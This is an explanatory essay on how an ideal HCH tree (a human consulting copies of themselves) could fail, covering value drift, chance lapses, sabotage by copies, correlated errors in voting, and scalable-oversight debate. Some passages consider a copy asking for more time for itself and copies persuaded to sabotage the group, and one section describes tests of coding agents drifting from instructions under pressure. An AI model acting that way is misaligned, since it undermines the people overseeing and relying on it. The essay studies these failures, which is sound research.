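# How an ideal HCH tree could fail: unreliability and misalignment in humans consulting copies of themselves

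## What HCH is and what would count as its failing

HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment about a person who answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. Paul Christiano (2018) defined the idea in *Humans Consulting HCH*, which first appeared in January 2016. Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. The text offers HCH as a way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment", roughly what that person would conclude after far more thought than one life allows. Alignment researchers have also treated HCH as a target for AI systems, because a system that learned to answer as the copies would might be much more capable than one person and still try to do what that person wants.

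That hope depends on whether the copies, working together, would be on that person's side. Training would add its own errors, making it hard to tell whether a bad answer came from the imitation or from the original. Ideal HCH uses exact copies and no training, so any bad answer would have to come from the original.

### Hugh and the machine

Christiano's example is a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. So the Hugh it imitates also has a machine, which imitates another Hugh with a machine, and so on. These copies form a tree. Each node is a copy of Hugh working on one question, and a subtree is a node together with every copy below it.

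An HCH tree may never produce an answer. Richard_Kennaway, a commenter under Christiano's post, pointed out that if the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the simulated Hugh must do the same, and so must the next one. Vaniver, another commenter, agreed that if Hugh forwards every question unchanged, the result is an endless chain of Hughs in which nobody does any work. Vaniver suggested that Hugh make a habit of answering the question if he can, and otherwise breaking it up, putting each piece to the machine separately and assembling the replies. Kennaway proposed a stricter rule that Hugh may only ask questions "smaller" than the one in front of him, in some ordering that cannot descend forever. Christiano conceded that without a rule of this sort, the definition has a class of solutions instead of one.

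HCH is a family of trees. Rafael Harth, in the same thread, wrote it with two subscripts, one for who the person is and one for how long each copy has to think. A tree of careful physicists who each have an hour is very different from a tree of credulous physicists who each have a week. Harth's version is infinitely large, and a finite one must also specify how many questions a copy may ask, how long a message may be, and how deep the tree goes.

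Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by a research organisation that studied how to split thinking among many people, gives each person 15 minutes. It also replaces fixed width and depth with a budget of calls. A copy who asks a question passes on part of their budget and gets back whatever the helper does not use. For theoretical purposes, Ought assumes that answers arrive instantly, because if waiting used up the asker's time, the whole tree would have to finish within the top person's 15 minutes. Stopping the clock would give real people extra time to think, but with ideal copies, Hugh can be frozen until the reply arrives. The easiest setting to overlook is message length. If a copy must be able to read every message in the time available, nobody can receive a list of a million items, let alone sort it.

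### A tree with ten levels

Under Christiano's post a commenter called cousin_it asked about a concrete case: each person has one day to think and can put ten questions to the next level, and there are ten levels in total. That gives one copy at the top, ten below, a hundred below those, and a billion on the tenth level:

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 person-days

This is about 3 million person-years. Copies at the bottom level account for nine-tenths of it, and each spends a day on its question with no one to ask. Each copy reads only one question and at most ten answers, so the Hugh at the top learns the results of a billion days of thought from ten messages.

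One task on Ought's list is to say how to invest $100,000 for the most social good. Suppose Hugh gives this task to the ten-level tree, and copies may look up facts that change slowly, which Ought thinks is probably acceptable. The copy on level 1 spends the morning working out what would settle the matter. It writes ten questions, including "How many deaths would $100,000 of malaria nets prevent?", and is then paused.

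On level 2, another Hugh opens the message and starts a fresh day. He has seen only the question about nets, not the original one. He can do the division but doesn't know the figures, so he asks what it costs to buy one net and get it to a household, and how many nets it takes to prevent one death. Two copies on level 3 each spend a day on one of these questions. One answers $5 and the other 1,000 nets (both numbers are invented). The level 2 copy resumes, works out that the money buys 20,000 nets and prevents about 20 deaths, notes how shaky this estimate is, and replies. The level 1 copy reads the reply alongside nine others, on topics such as schools and vaccines, and writes a recommendation.

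Vaniver gave the example of proving a mathematical conjecture. Hugh sees that he could prove it if he had three lemmas, so he asks copies of himself to prove them, and those copies ask for smaller lemmas in turn. Because messages travel only up and down the tree, copies in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times without knowing it.

Strong HCH is a variant that loosens the traffic between copies. In plain HCH a helper answers once and that is the end of it. In strong HCH, as Ought describes the mechanism, Hugh can keep a pointer, a short label that stands for a stored message or for another copy at a particular moment. He can go back to the copy who priced the nets and ask whether the $5 included delivery, or pass the label to a third copy who then questions the same one. Pointers also get round the limit on message length, since Hugh can work on a book by opening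 a few sentences at a time. Nothing in this scheme ever changes after the fact. A follow-up question produces a new version of the helper who remembers the exchange, and the old version stays available. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano accepted as a reasonable account of his views, has a looser picture in which copies talk to one another directly and share a memory that all of them can read and write. Ought is wary of that. A copy in the strict scheme has a clear job, to return whatever most helps the one who asked, and the job gets murky once a copy can alter things in distant parts of the tree. (Zhu also notes that Christiano came to say "HCH" for the strong version while most people meant the plain one. The plain sense is the one to keep in mind.)

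### How much such a tree could work out

Christiano guessed that the ten-level tree is in the ballpark of "go from no calculus to general relativity". He added that this depends on the human and assumes that the copies can use pointers, that it is hard to know, and that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it, who was less optimistic, replied that one day isn't enough even to get fluent with calculus and asked whether Christiano could describe a typical day for someone at each level, but the thread contains no answer.

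A tree has no obvious place to store what its members learn. A copy on level 4 who gets a question about curved spacetime starts with what Hugh knows and has to learn the rest from the message and ten replies. Zhu considers the same problem with a Hugh who knows no calculus and has to design a rocket. Zhu thinks plain HCH would struggle but strong HCH might succeed, with the accumulated knowledge held in shared memory and the people acting as workers, like ants in a colony. Zhu admits to being confused about the details. The ant comparison also raises a concern. If the tree can build a rocket that no Hugh in it understands, then Hugh's good sense is applied only to the small pieces that individual copies handle, and never to the rocket as a whole.

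Kennaway had a different complaint, that Hugh gets the same answer he would have reached unaided, only faster. That seems right as far as it goes, but the ten-level tree saves him 3 million years, which is a lot of thinking time. Zhu's optimism about what that much time can achieve rests on guesses that nobody can check. Zhu guesses that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ multiplies the time by 100, so a person with an IQ of 120 would need 2 billion years. By those figures, the tree has ample time for a Hugh with an IQ of 160 (200,000 years) but too little for one with an IQ of 140 (20 million). The estimates also assume one mind that goes on reflecting, whereas the tree consists of single days of thought joined by messages.

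### What would count as failure

The simplest failure is a wrong answer. Suppose the level 3 copy reported the factory price of a net and forgot delivery, and a net actually costs $10. Then the money prevents 10 deaths, and the nets may no longer be the best buy, so Hugh may give to the wrong cause even though everyone involved was trying to help.

A tree can also return an answer that serves a goal other than Hugh's. For example, one of the copies comparing charities might be won over by a very persuasive document and from then on slant every reply in favour of a fund that the document's author runs. Each fact in the final recommendation might be true, but the recommendation would serve the author's purposes instead of Hugh's. This is worse for Hugh than an honest mistake, because the copies he would ask to check the answer may be the ones slanting it.

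HCH could also fail by giving an answer that Hugh would not endorse on reflection. Every copy might be honest and get the sums right, but during a very long argument about what "social good" means, the copies might persuade themselves of a moral view that Hugh would reject if he had time to hear all the objections. Zhu describes a closely related problem, in which an assistant that reasons only in ways its user approves of might still lead the user to almost any conclusion. Zhu's example is a user who accidentally ends up as a suicide bomber. Zhu calls this problem potentially severe, but says that Christiano isn't trying to prevent it, on the grounds that a very clever human assistant could do the same.

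This last kind of failure is impossible if HCH defines Hugh's enlightened judgment, because whatever the tree says is then what Hugh would endorse. But Christiano proposed HCH as the best precise specification he had, with "plenty of problems", and a specification can fail to match what it is meant to specify. So there must be some notion of good reflection outside the tree to judge it by. Nobody has a precise version of that notion, and nobody has watched a person reflect for 3 million years, which makes this failure the hardest to recognise.

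### The simple argument for safety

Corrigibility is the property that is supposed to protect Hugh. An agent is corrigible if it honestly tries to help the person it serves and to keep that person informed and in control. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) defines a corrigible AI system as one that helps its users find out whether they built the right system and fix it if they didn't, avoid unpleasant surprises, clarify their own preferences, keep effective control of their resources, and make sure that all this continues. Other writers had often used the term for something much narrower, such as respecting an off-switch. A corrigible copy of Hugh says "I don't know" when it doesn't know, and it doesn't try to manipulate whoever reads its answer. A corrigible tree can still get the price of a net wrong, but it won't knowingly serve anyone other than Hugh, and it leaves him able to notice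 mistakes and undo them.

The argument that HCH is safe goes like this. Suppose Hugh is corrigible. The copies on the bottom level consult nobody, so their answers are Hugh's own and come in good faith. A copy one level up is Hugh again, this time with ten honest helpers, so this answer comes in good faith too. Carry on up the levels and the whole tree means well. Christiano calls good intent an "inductive invariant" here, a property that survives each round of combining agents into a bigger one. (A more guarded Hugh would make the argument more secure, at some cost in what the tree can do.)

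Christiano asks for corrigibility, and not simply for Hugh's values, because he thinks corrigibility corrects its own errors. Zhu grants that when one well-meaning assistant delegates to another, and so on for a hundred layers, the last one will by default have an extremely distorted idea of what the first person cared about. But Christiano argues that a corrigible agent with a slightly wrong picture of what you want also wants to improve that picture, so small errors shrink instead of adding up. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam, though he says the reasoning is "still not quite right and not at all formal". The case looks stronger with exact copies, since every node starts the day with all of Hugh's values. But a node learns what its work is for only through a message, and the sender can leave that out.

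The doubtful step in the induction is from well-meaning copies to a well-meaning tree. Zhu gives two examples of groups that go wrong even though every agent means well. In one, the user wants more revenue for YouTube, some agents choose "more views" as a subgoal, and other agents, who don't know what the views are for, competently raise the number by counting each view three times. In the other, a group of agents meets some strange input, perhaps a weirdly compelling argument, and starts to behave unpredictably or work against the user. The first example contradicts the assumption that agents who each mean well will also act well as a group. The second contradicts the assumption that a Hugh who meant well before reading a message will still mean well afterwards, whatever the message was. The induction relies on both assumptions at every level, and Zhu lists how to combine agents without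 introducing misaligned behaviour as an open question in Christiano's agenda.

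## Whether one person stays reliable over a long deliberation

The argument for HCH's safety starts with a single Hugh who has no helpers and answers in good faith. But his good faith may depend on how long he has been working. A man who starts out honest and careful might be neither after a year alone with a question about malaria nets. The designer of an HCH tree can choose how long each copy thinks, but both short and long limits cause problems.

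### Fifteen minutes or a year

Suppose a machine records Hugh's mental state when he is rested, and every copy starts from that recording. Under Ought's limit, each copy works for at most 15 minutes, so none would get tired, even though the ten-level tree would contain about 32,000 years of thought. No human organisation can do that much thinking without fatigue. Its staff also get bored and fall out with each other, and after a few years some care more about their department than about its purpose. Fifteen minutes is too short for any of these problems to develop in a copy of Hugh.

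The drawback is that nobody in the tree can learn anything that takes longer than 15 minutes. Other Hughs can send a copy the definition of a derivative, but they can't send him the fluency that comes from doing a few hundred exercises. The tree may still get by in the way Zhu hoped it would with the rocket, though nobody knows how many tasks that would work for.

If each copy has a year, he can work through a calculus textbook and go on to physics, or read everything written about malaria nets. But by the time he writes his answer, he will have changed from the Hugh who was recorded. He may have stopped caring about the question, or come to care about nothing else. He may have adopted a theory that seems to explain everything, with no friends around to tell him it's wrong. His values may also have changed, perhaps for good reasons. The safety argument depends on Hugh being corrigible, but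 anyone who checked that he was did so before the year began.

A long time limit also makes the copies less alike. After 15 minutes, two Hughs in different branches are still almost the same person, and each will read the other's notes much as the writer meant them. After a year, the Hugh working on nets is a sort of health economist, and another working on our duties to future generations is a sort of philosopher. A third Hugh who has to combine their answers can't easily check either specialist's work.

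How much a long deliberation threatens reliability depends on the task. A mathematician can spend a year on a lemma without changing their values, and other people can check the proof. If the question is what Hugh ought to value, a year of thought is supposed to change his mind, so an outside observer may not be able to tell whether it has corrupted his values or improved them.

### Drift in the notes

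A short time limit keeps Hugh from changing, but the project can still change. A year of thinking about what "social good" means could be run as a relay in which each Hugh works for 15 minutes and leaves a page of notes for the next. This would take about 35,000 Hughs. Suppose the four-hundredth opens the notes and reads that insect suffering outweighs everything else, that this is settled, and that his job is to estimate the cost per insect. He is surprised and would like to go through the argument, but it fills 300 earlier pages and he has 14 minutes left. The notes are in his own style and come from someone he trusts, so he makes the estimate. Every Hugh in the relay is fresh and means well, but together they can reach a view that none of them would have accepted after reading the whole argument.

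A plain tree with ten levels limits this, because a line of messages passes through only ten people on the way down and the same ten on the way back. Strong HCH removes the limit, because its stored notes can keep growing as long as the budget lasts. It could also bring back fatigue. If every follow-up question comes with another 15 minutes, a copy who answers a thousand of them has worked for more than ten days without a break.

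Still, a good reason to prefer drift in the notes to drift in the man is that the notes can be checked. Another Hugh, with Tuesday morning's values, can compare page 400 with page 1 and look for where the insects came in. Nobody can inspect a year of somebody's moods that way. But the checker has only 15 minutes too, so checking a long argument takes many checkers, and then somebody who hasn't read the whole argument either has to put their findings together.

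### Kim and the 10,000 years

Even a very reliable person becomes unreliable if the task is long enough. Kim, a character in an explanation of Christiano's research plans, is very unlikely to steal just for fun, but each year there is a small chance that Kim's motives change. Kim will almost certainly get through one lifetime without stealing for fun. But if both the task and Kim's life were extended to 10,000 years, those small chances would add up, and Kim would no longer be reliable.

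If the chance of a lapse is *p* each year and the years are independent, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose *p* is one in 10,000 (an invented figure). Kim then has a 99.2% chance of going 80 years without a theft, but only a 37% chance of going 10,000. To have a 99% chance over the longer period, Kim would need a yearly risk of about one in a million. Confirming a risk that low with the usual 95% confidence would require watching people like Kim for about 3 million person-years without seeing a theft.

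In the example, Kim is also more likely to steal again the year after a theft. If every lapse lasts only a year, a Kim with a one-in-10,000 chance of lapsing each year can expect one bad year in 10,000. If the first lapse is permanent, she can expect about 3,700. So a designer who can't make lapses rarer could still prevent many bad years by making them shorter.

HCH with a short time limit does exactly that. A Hugh who goes wrong at ten past nine is gone by a quarter past, and the next copy starts from the same recording as before. Only his message survives him. On the other hand, the tree has 1.1 billion copies, and even if only one in a million goes wrong, that makes about 1,100 bad messages. Many would do little harm. One that reached the top Hugh, in answer to one of his ten questions, might ruin the final recommendation. (Letting several copies vote on each answer is the obvious remedy,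 and it works best when lapses strike copies separately.)

Kim's thefts are also random, like a dice roll each year. But over centuries of deliberation, a person's own reasoning could also lead them astray. After 4,000 years of reading about property, Kim might come to believe that stealing is fine. A yearly probability describes that risk poorly, because the risk depends on which arguments exist and which of them Kim would find convincing. Two copies of Kim with the same books might therefore go wrong in the same century.

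### "A human thinking for 10,000 years"

People who explain HCH often say that it should give the benefits of one human thinking for a very long time. Alignment researchers have argued about whether that comparison makes sense. One objection is that nobody in HCH thinks for long, and that the tree looks more like an endless bureaucracy.

Defenders answer with examples like choosing where to buy a house. A person with unlimited time could visit every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities and judge each one for safety, price and things to do. Many copies could do the same in an afternoon. A separate copy would judge each feature of each neighbourhood, others would form an overall view of each place, and a knockout tournament would pick the winner. This works because the task breaks into pieces that a copy can handle alone. It is much less clear that it would work for writing a novel, since how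 good a chapter is depends on all the others.

The defenders also concede that the long-thinking human is an aid to intuition, and that the alignment plan needs only a weaker claim, that a large team of non-expert copies can do what an expert does. They admit that nobody has said what "a human thinking for 10,000 years" means. The human might or might not have company, or someone to repair their memory, which didn't evolve to hold 10,000 years, and these conditions would affect who they are at the end. The idea also depends on the assumption that the person still wants what they wanted at the start, which Kim's case puts in doubt. A tree that matched this human perfectly would reproduce any change in what they want.

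So the comparison can't establish that HCH is safe, but it helps to identify what each option depends on. The long-lived human would have to stay sane, and the short-lived copies would have to write good notes.

### Knowing that you are a copy

Hugh may also behave differently once he works out what he is. If he has read the definition of HCH and finds a question in front of him and a machine beside him, he should conclude that he is almost certainly a copy, because only one Hugh in the ten-level tree is at the top. He should also conclude that he will stop existing when he sends his answer.

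Some people wouldn't mind this, because they would think of it as losing 15 minutes of memory, as patients do under some sedatives, while Hugh carries on elsewhere. Others would think of it as death. A copy who felt that way might spend his 15 minutes on a farewell, do the work badly, or use his message to ask for more time. Asking for more time would be a small step away from corrigibility, because the copy would want something for himself that the Hugh above him could give. A longer limit delays the end but gives the copy more to lose, since after a year he has a year of memories that nobody else has.

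All this is guesswork, since no one has ever been a copy. But however Hugh reacts to being one, every copy starts with the same tendency to react that way, which makes this different from Kim's occasional lapse. A designer could choose a person who has thought about being a copy and doesn't mind, or could hide the truth from the copies. Hiding it seems worse, because the copies would then reason from a false picture of their own situation, and a clever Hugh would work out the truth anyway.

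### What isolation does to people

The closest thing anyone has tried to a long time limit is confinement. In the Mars-500 project, six men lived in a mock spaceship in Moscow for 520 days, from June 2010 to November 2011. *During the Long Way to Mars*, a paper on the project, describes the crew as three Russians, two Europeans and a Chinese man, with an average age of 32. The organisers selected them partly for their physical and mental health. The men had a weekly work schedule, delayed communication with the outside, and a simulated Mars landing halfway through.

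All six men finished the mission without major health problems, according to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*, a paper on a similar experiment. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* reports that they averaged about 7.4 hours of sleep a day, and that five of them slept more as the mission went on. The sixth, crewmember *f*, slept less and less because he had growing trouble falling asleep. He gave the highest average stress ratings and the worst ratings for sleep quality, and he was the only one whose performance suffered on a short test of alertness.

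One man in six is only a very rough estimate. With so small a crew, the true share of people who would struggle like this could be below 1% or above 60%. For HCH, though, the share matters less than which kind of person Hugh is. A space agency with one bad sleeper still has five good ones, but everyone in a tree made from crewmember *f* would be a copy of him. His selectors hadn't screened him out beforehand.

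A short trial might not have exposed him. The project had run a 105-day pilot with another crew of six, and the paper on the 180-day experiment reports that the pilot crew's stress levels, stress hormones and sleep patterns did not change. Someone who tested Hugh for three months before giving every copy a year could easily get the same reassuring result.

Mars-500 is an imperfect comparison for HCH. The crew had company, a shared goal and a date for going home, whereas a Hugh who deliberates for a year has only messages from other Hughs. On the other hand, a designer could give a simulated Hugh more pleasant surroundings than the crew's cramped quarters. More importantly, these measurements cover sleep, stress and alertness. Nobody tested whether the crew's moral views had changed, or whether they would have given more self-serving advice on day 500 than on day 1. A 10,000-year deliberation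 would also last about 7,000 times as long as the mission.

### What discussion does to opinions

Experiments on group discussion offer closer evidence about changes of opinion. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 Colorado citizens. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Discussion moved the liberals further left on all three topics and the conservatives further right. Members of each group also agreed more with one another at the end, even in the opinions they wrote down anonymously.

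Hugh's copies are a very like-minded group. If he leans towards some view, most of the arguments that occur to them will favour it, and a Hugh who reads ten of their answers may mistake ten versions of his own hunch for ten independent pieces of evidence. That could happen however short the time limit is. But part of the effect in Colorado may have come from wanting to fit in, and a Hugh who never meets his colleagues feels less of that pressure. He also knows that they are copies of him, so he can learn to discount their agreement, which might weaken the effect further.

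### Drift in language models

Researchers have begun to measure a related kind of drift in AI agents built on language models. In one method, they give a coding agent a standing instruction that favours one value over another, then have it carry out 12 programming requests in a row. In some runs, the files it works on contain pressure to go against the instruction. Comparing these with runs without pressure separates the effect of the pressure from the effect of a long job. The researchers also repeat the experiment with the two values swapped. If the agent gives way more readily in one direction than the other, the difference suggests which value it favoured.

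We can learn little about ideal HCH from these tests, because its members are exact copies of a human, not language models. The results matter more for any system trained to imitate the tree. But the same design would work well for testing Hugh. An experimenter could give people a brief, have them work on it for weeks among documents that encourage departing from it, and compare them with a second group whose documents don't. If people mostly drift towards what they privately preferred, fresh copies will drift the same way, and resetting them every 15 minutes will slow the drift without changing its direction.

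### Whether to trust the one who has thought longest

If a year-long Hugh comes back calm, healthy and sincere, but with values that the Tuesday Hugh finds strange, should the Tuesday Hugh defer to him? Philosophers face a similar question because many of them have proposed that what is good for a person is whatever that person would want if fully informed. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argued that no single adviser could know from the inside what all of a person's possible lives would be like, since some experiences rule out others. Someone who has seen everything modern society offers, for example, can't find out how it feels to grow up in a closed religious community and know nothing else. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), doubted that the adviser would have any authority. To take in so many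 lives, the adviser would need a different character from the person who asked, who might then have no reason to listen. A defender can reply that the adviser's job is to say what would be good for the person as they are now. This helps a little, but an adviser with odd values may still give odd advice about that person's life.

Joe Carlsmith (2021) takes this worry further in *On the limits of idealized values*. He imagines galaxy Joe, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world is full of tiny mirror-like machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns. Galaxy Joe thinks the patterns probably aren't conscious, and he can't explain their appeal except by comparing them to abstract jazz. Carlsmith could create that world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe says that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe might see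 something precious that Carlsmith can't, or he might have turned into an alien.

On the view Carlsmith is examining, a thing is valuable to you *because* your idealized self would value it, so we have nothing else to check galaxy Joe's answers against, as we would if values were like arithmetic. Carlsmith gives a more ordinary case, a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about this book can predict that reading it would make her an egoist, and that she would be glad she read it, but she can't tell from this whether the book is enlightening or a kind of brainwashing. Even if she read every book in the library, her final values might depend on whether she started with the Stoics or with that novel.

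Hugh's present preferences about how to be idealized may conflict or be mistaken, and if they determine the procedure, nothing is left to correct them. Asking what his idealized self would choose is circular, because that self depends on the procedure. Hugh's later approval wouldn't show that the procedure was good, since one that brainwashed him into loving paperclips could also convince him that the brainwashing had improved his understanding.

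One of Carlsmith's examples closely resembles HCH. Suppose that what is valuable for you is whatever ten copies of you would conclude after a thousand years, provided that a second set of ten, given a thousand years to examine each step, would endorse it. Carlsmith asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. Any stopping point looks arbitrary, since a longer process might catch a mistake. The settings of an HCH tree are just as arbitrary, and so is the choice of when to record Hugh. If Hugh would reach different moral conclusions with 15 minutes than with a year, the definition doesn't determine which one is his enlightened judgment.

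One reply is that the answers may converge, so that more time and more copies eventually make no difference, which Carlsmith allows would be convenient. Another is to accept some vagueness, as we do with the word "bald". Even if a thousand idealized Hughs disagree, hardly any of them will want to fill the universe with helium, and Hugh might reasonably prefer the world any of them would make to the one he would make today. These replies seem strong enough if Hugh only wants good advice, but weaker if someone wants HCH to *define* what Hugh should value, because then every disagreement between settings is a gap in the definition.

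*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012), which predates HCH, tried to write down a goal that an AI could safely pursue. Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means giving an AI a goal by describing a process that would work out the goal, instead of stating the goal itself. Christiano's process was a hypothetical human reflecting with the help of a very powerful computer. The AI would only have to reason about what the process would produce, not run it. Christiano didn't think this was an adequate solution to controlling AI, but claimed that, as far as Christiano knew, it was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without restrictions wouldn't obviously end badly. Galaxy Joe is less of a problem for a claim this modest, although the person who asked for advice might well consider a world of flickering mirrors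 terrible.

A short time limit gives HCH some protection that the 2012 scheme lacks, because no copy of Hugh deliberates long enough to change much. The Hugh who writes the final answer can refuse a recommendation from his helpers if he can't see the point of it. However, he will also refuse a good recommendation if it takes six months to understand why it is good.

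## Chance lapses and the flaws every copy shares

A rested Hugh with only a short time to work can still have a bad day. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he is struck by "an irresistible urge to watch the world burn". As with Kim's thefts, one lifetime would probably pass without such a day, but the ten-level tree would contain about 1,111 of them on average, and the chance of it containing none is less than one in 10⁴⁸².

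Reliability amplification means combining several mostly reliable agents so that chance lapses become rarer. Christiano thinks it is probably possible, because if everyone in a large group lapses only very rarely, two of them will hardly ever lapse at once.

### A vote of three

The simplest method is to give each question to three copies and go with the majority. If each copy lapses with probability *p*, and the lapses are independent, the majority goes wrong only when at least two copies lapse together:

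3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 3*p*²

With *p* at one in a million, this comes to 3 in a trillion. Over 1.1 billion questions, the expected number of failures is about 0.003, so the chance that any vote fails is roughly one in 300. Hugh can save a third of the work by asking two copies first and consulting another only if they disagree.

Counting votes is easy when the question is how much a net costs, but if the question is how to invest $100,000, three sensible Hughs may write three different recommendations. They could instead discuss the question, each propose an answer, and then each approve as many of the proposals as they like. This works only if the sensible Hughs can recognise each other's good answers. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and every copy picks at random. If nobody can tell whether someone else's answer is good, no vote will get the failure rate below 1%. HCH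 should do fairly well here, since Hugh is good at following his own reasoning, and a Hugh who has lapsed is no cleverer than the two who have to judge his answer.

If three perfect simulations start from the same recording and read the same question, they may think the same thoughts and write the same answer, which would make a vote among them worthless. For the vote to help, something has to differ between them, such as random noise in the simulated brain, the wording of the question, or the day of the recording.

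### What the extra copies cost

Having three copies vote on each question increases the work by a factor that compounds from level to level. If each copy asks ten questions and three copies answer each of those, every copy has 30 helpers instead of ten. A ten-level tree then takes about 20 trillion person-days, some 18,000 times as many as before. With the original number of person-days, the tree could have only seven levels.

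Sharing answers avoids this. The three copies who work on a question agree on one list of ten smaller questions and read the same ten replies. The total is then 3.3 billion person-days, and the figure of 0.003 failures is for this shared design. But if a vote on level 6 goes wrong, all three Hughs on level 5 read the same bad answer, and voting among themselves won't correct it.

The larger tree is much safer against chance lapses. It holds so many votes that about 20 would fail, but each failure would mislead only one of three Hughs, and the other two, who asked their own helpers, would outvote him.

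### Which lapses reach the top

Most lapses happen near the bottom of the tree. Without voting, the expected number is about 1,000 on the bottom level, 100 on level 9 and 10 on level 8, and the chance of any lapse in the top six levels is only about one in ten. A bad answer from the bottom has to get past nine readers before it affects the final recommendation.

Suppose a bad answer spoils its reader's own answer with probability *r*. The expected number of lapses that reach the top is then

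*p* × (1 + 10*r* + (10*r*)² + … + (10*r*)⁹)

About 2.4 lapses get through if *r* is 0.5, 0.03 if it is 0.3, and 0.00001 if it is 0.1. Because each Hugh has ten helpers, he needs to stop at least nine in ten bad answers. If he stops fewer, each extra level adds more errors than the readers above can remove.

How many he stops depends on what he does with the answers. If ten helpers estimate the same number, he can throw out a silly figure. If he is building a proof from three lemmas, one false lemma ruins it. The worst case is probably a contest. If ten helpers each suggest a charity and Hugh picks the most impressive, a lapsed copy who invents one that saves a life for a dollar will beat nine honest ones. A copy with a destructive urge would also try to make a bad answer look good, so *r* is likely to be higher for sabotage than for slips of arithmetic. (It would be higher still if the bad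 answer could turn its reader into another saboteur.)

### Questions that make every copy lapse

A decent person seems unlikely to turn destructive purely by chance. Many lapses may have a trigger, possibly in the question itself. Christiano points out that if a clever argument persuades one copy to sabotage the group, showing it to ten copies will persuade all ten.

Suppose that only one lapse in a thousand comes from the question itself. Then one question in a billion would make any Hugh go wrong, and the tree asks 1.1 billion questions. Voting removes nearly all the other lapses but leaves about one failure in the tree, whether three copies vote or a thousand. Someone who knew Hugh's weakness could also write such a question on purpose, and then its rarity would be no protection. One failure is also only an average. Copies in different branches often ask the same thing, so a tree might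 contain no dangerous question, or the same one a thousand times.

Voting can make a wrong answer more likely on questions that are merely hard. If each copy has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of a thousand is almost always wrong.

A common way to describe shared error is to ask how many independent voters a committee is worth. *Model Capability Dominates*, on using language models for competition mathematics, gives the formula

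*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

where *N* is the number of voters and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. By this formula, as *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates, eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth only 2.6 independent ones. *Odds Law* (2026) works out that a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten.

The formula measures how steady the vote share is, so it can mislead about rare disasters. In Hugh's case the correlation is only about 0.001, which makes a huge committee equivalent to a thousand independent voters, yet it would still fail about once per tree. *Odds Law* proves that as a committee grows, its error rate approaches the chance that something the voters share makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right. For Hugh that chance is one in a billion. If shared influences never made him more likely to be wrong than right, the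 error rate would still fall to zero as the committee grew, but more slowly than with independent voters.

### Votes among copies of one model

Unlike Hugh, a language model can be run many times on the same question, and random sampling makes its answers vary, so they can be put to a vote. The most encouraging result is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), where a small model solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks. For each move, the system sampled fresh runs of the model until one answer was three votes ahead. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. According to the paper's analysis, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a tree with billions of questions would not need an enormous number of votes on each one.

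The errors of the model Meyerson and colleagues tested were close to independent. When they ran it twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step failed both times. But they gave it the full strategy and the position of the disks every time, and each move had one correct answer. Even so, one step out of the million took 18 votes, because the model kept making the same mistakes about which disk was on top. They also threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, which reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. Hugh could likewise discard rambling replies.

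On less mechanical tasks, copies repeat the same mistakes much more often. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had got wrong, sampled 15 more answers to each, and counted the questions on which all 15 repeated the original mistake. Across nine models, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many errors that never varied, or slightly more. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), models planned workflows and a majority vote picked the plan. When the vote was run a second time for one model, it chose the same wrong plan again on 24 of 25 tasks.

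More thinking may make the remaining errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning. On hard science questions with four options, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 65% of the time without reasoning and 77% with it. Random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and overall the two effects roughly cancelled out. If Hugh is similar, giving each copy a day instead of 15 minutes would lead to fewer mistakes, but a vote would catch a smaller share of them.

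### Planning for errors that nobody can locate

In a 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute considered how to handle shared human errors in debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and humans answer the small questions the argument depends on. If the humans err at random, the procedure can consult more of them. If they are systematically wrong about some questions, it has to reach the answer without relying on those questions, even though nobody has identified them.

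Irving starts by assuming that people are wrong on at most a small fraction *ε* of questions. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may replace the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives whatever Bob changes. In the $100,000 example, a case for malaria nets that rests entirely on a price of $5 fails, because Bob can change the price. A case that draws on several separate lines of evidence might survive.

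The fraction of questions people answer correctly depends on which questions are counted. People may be right about nearly all the questions they normally hear, but wrong about most of the strange questions that skilled debaters steer towards. An HCH tree could produce such questions without anyone intending it, since a question nine levels down may be unlike anything Hugh has been asked.

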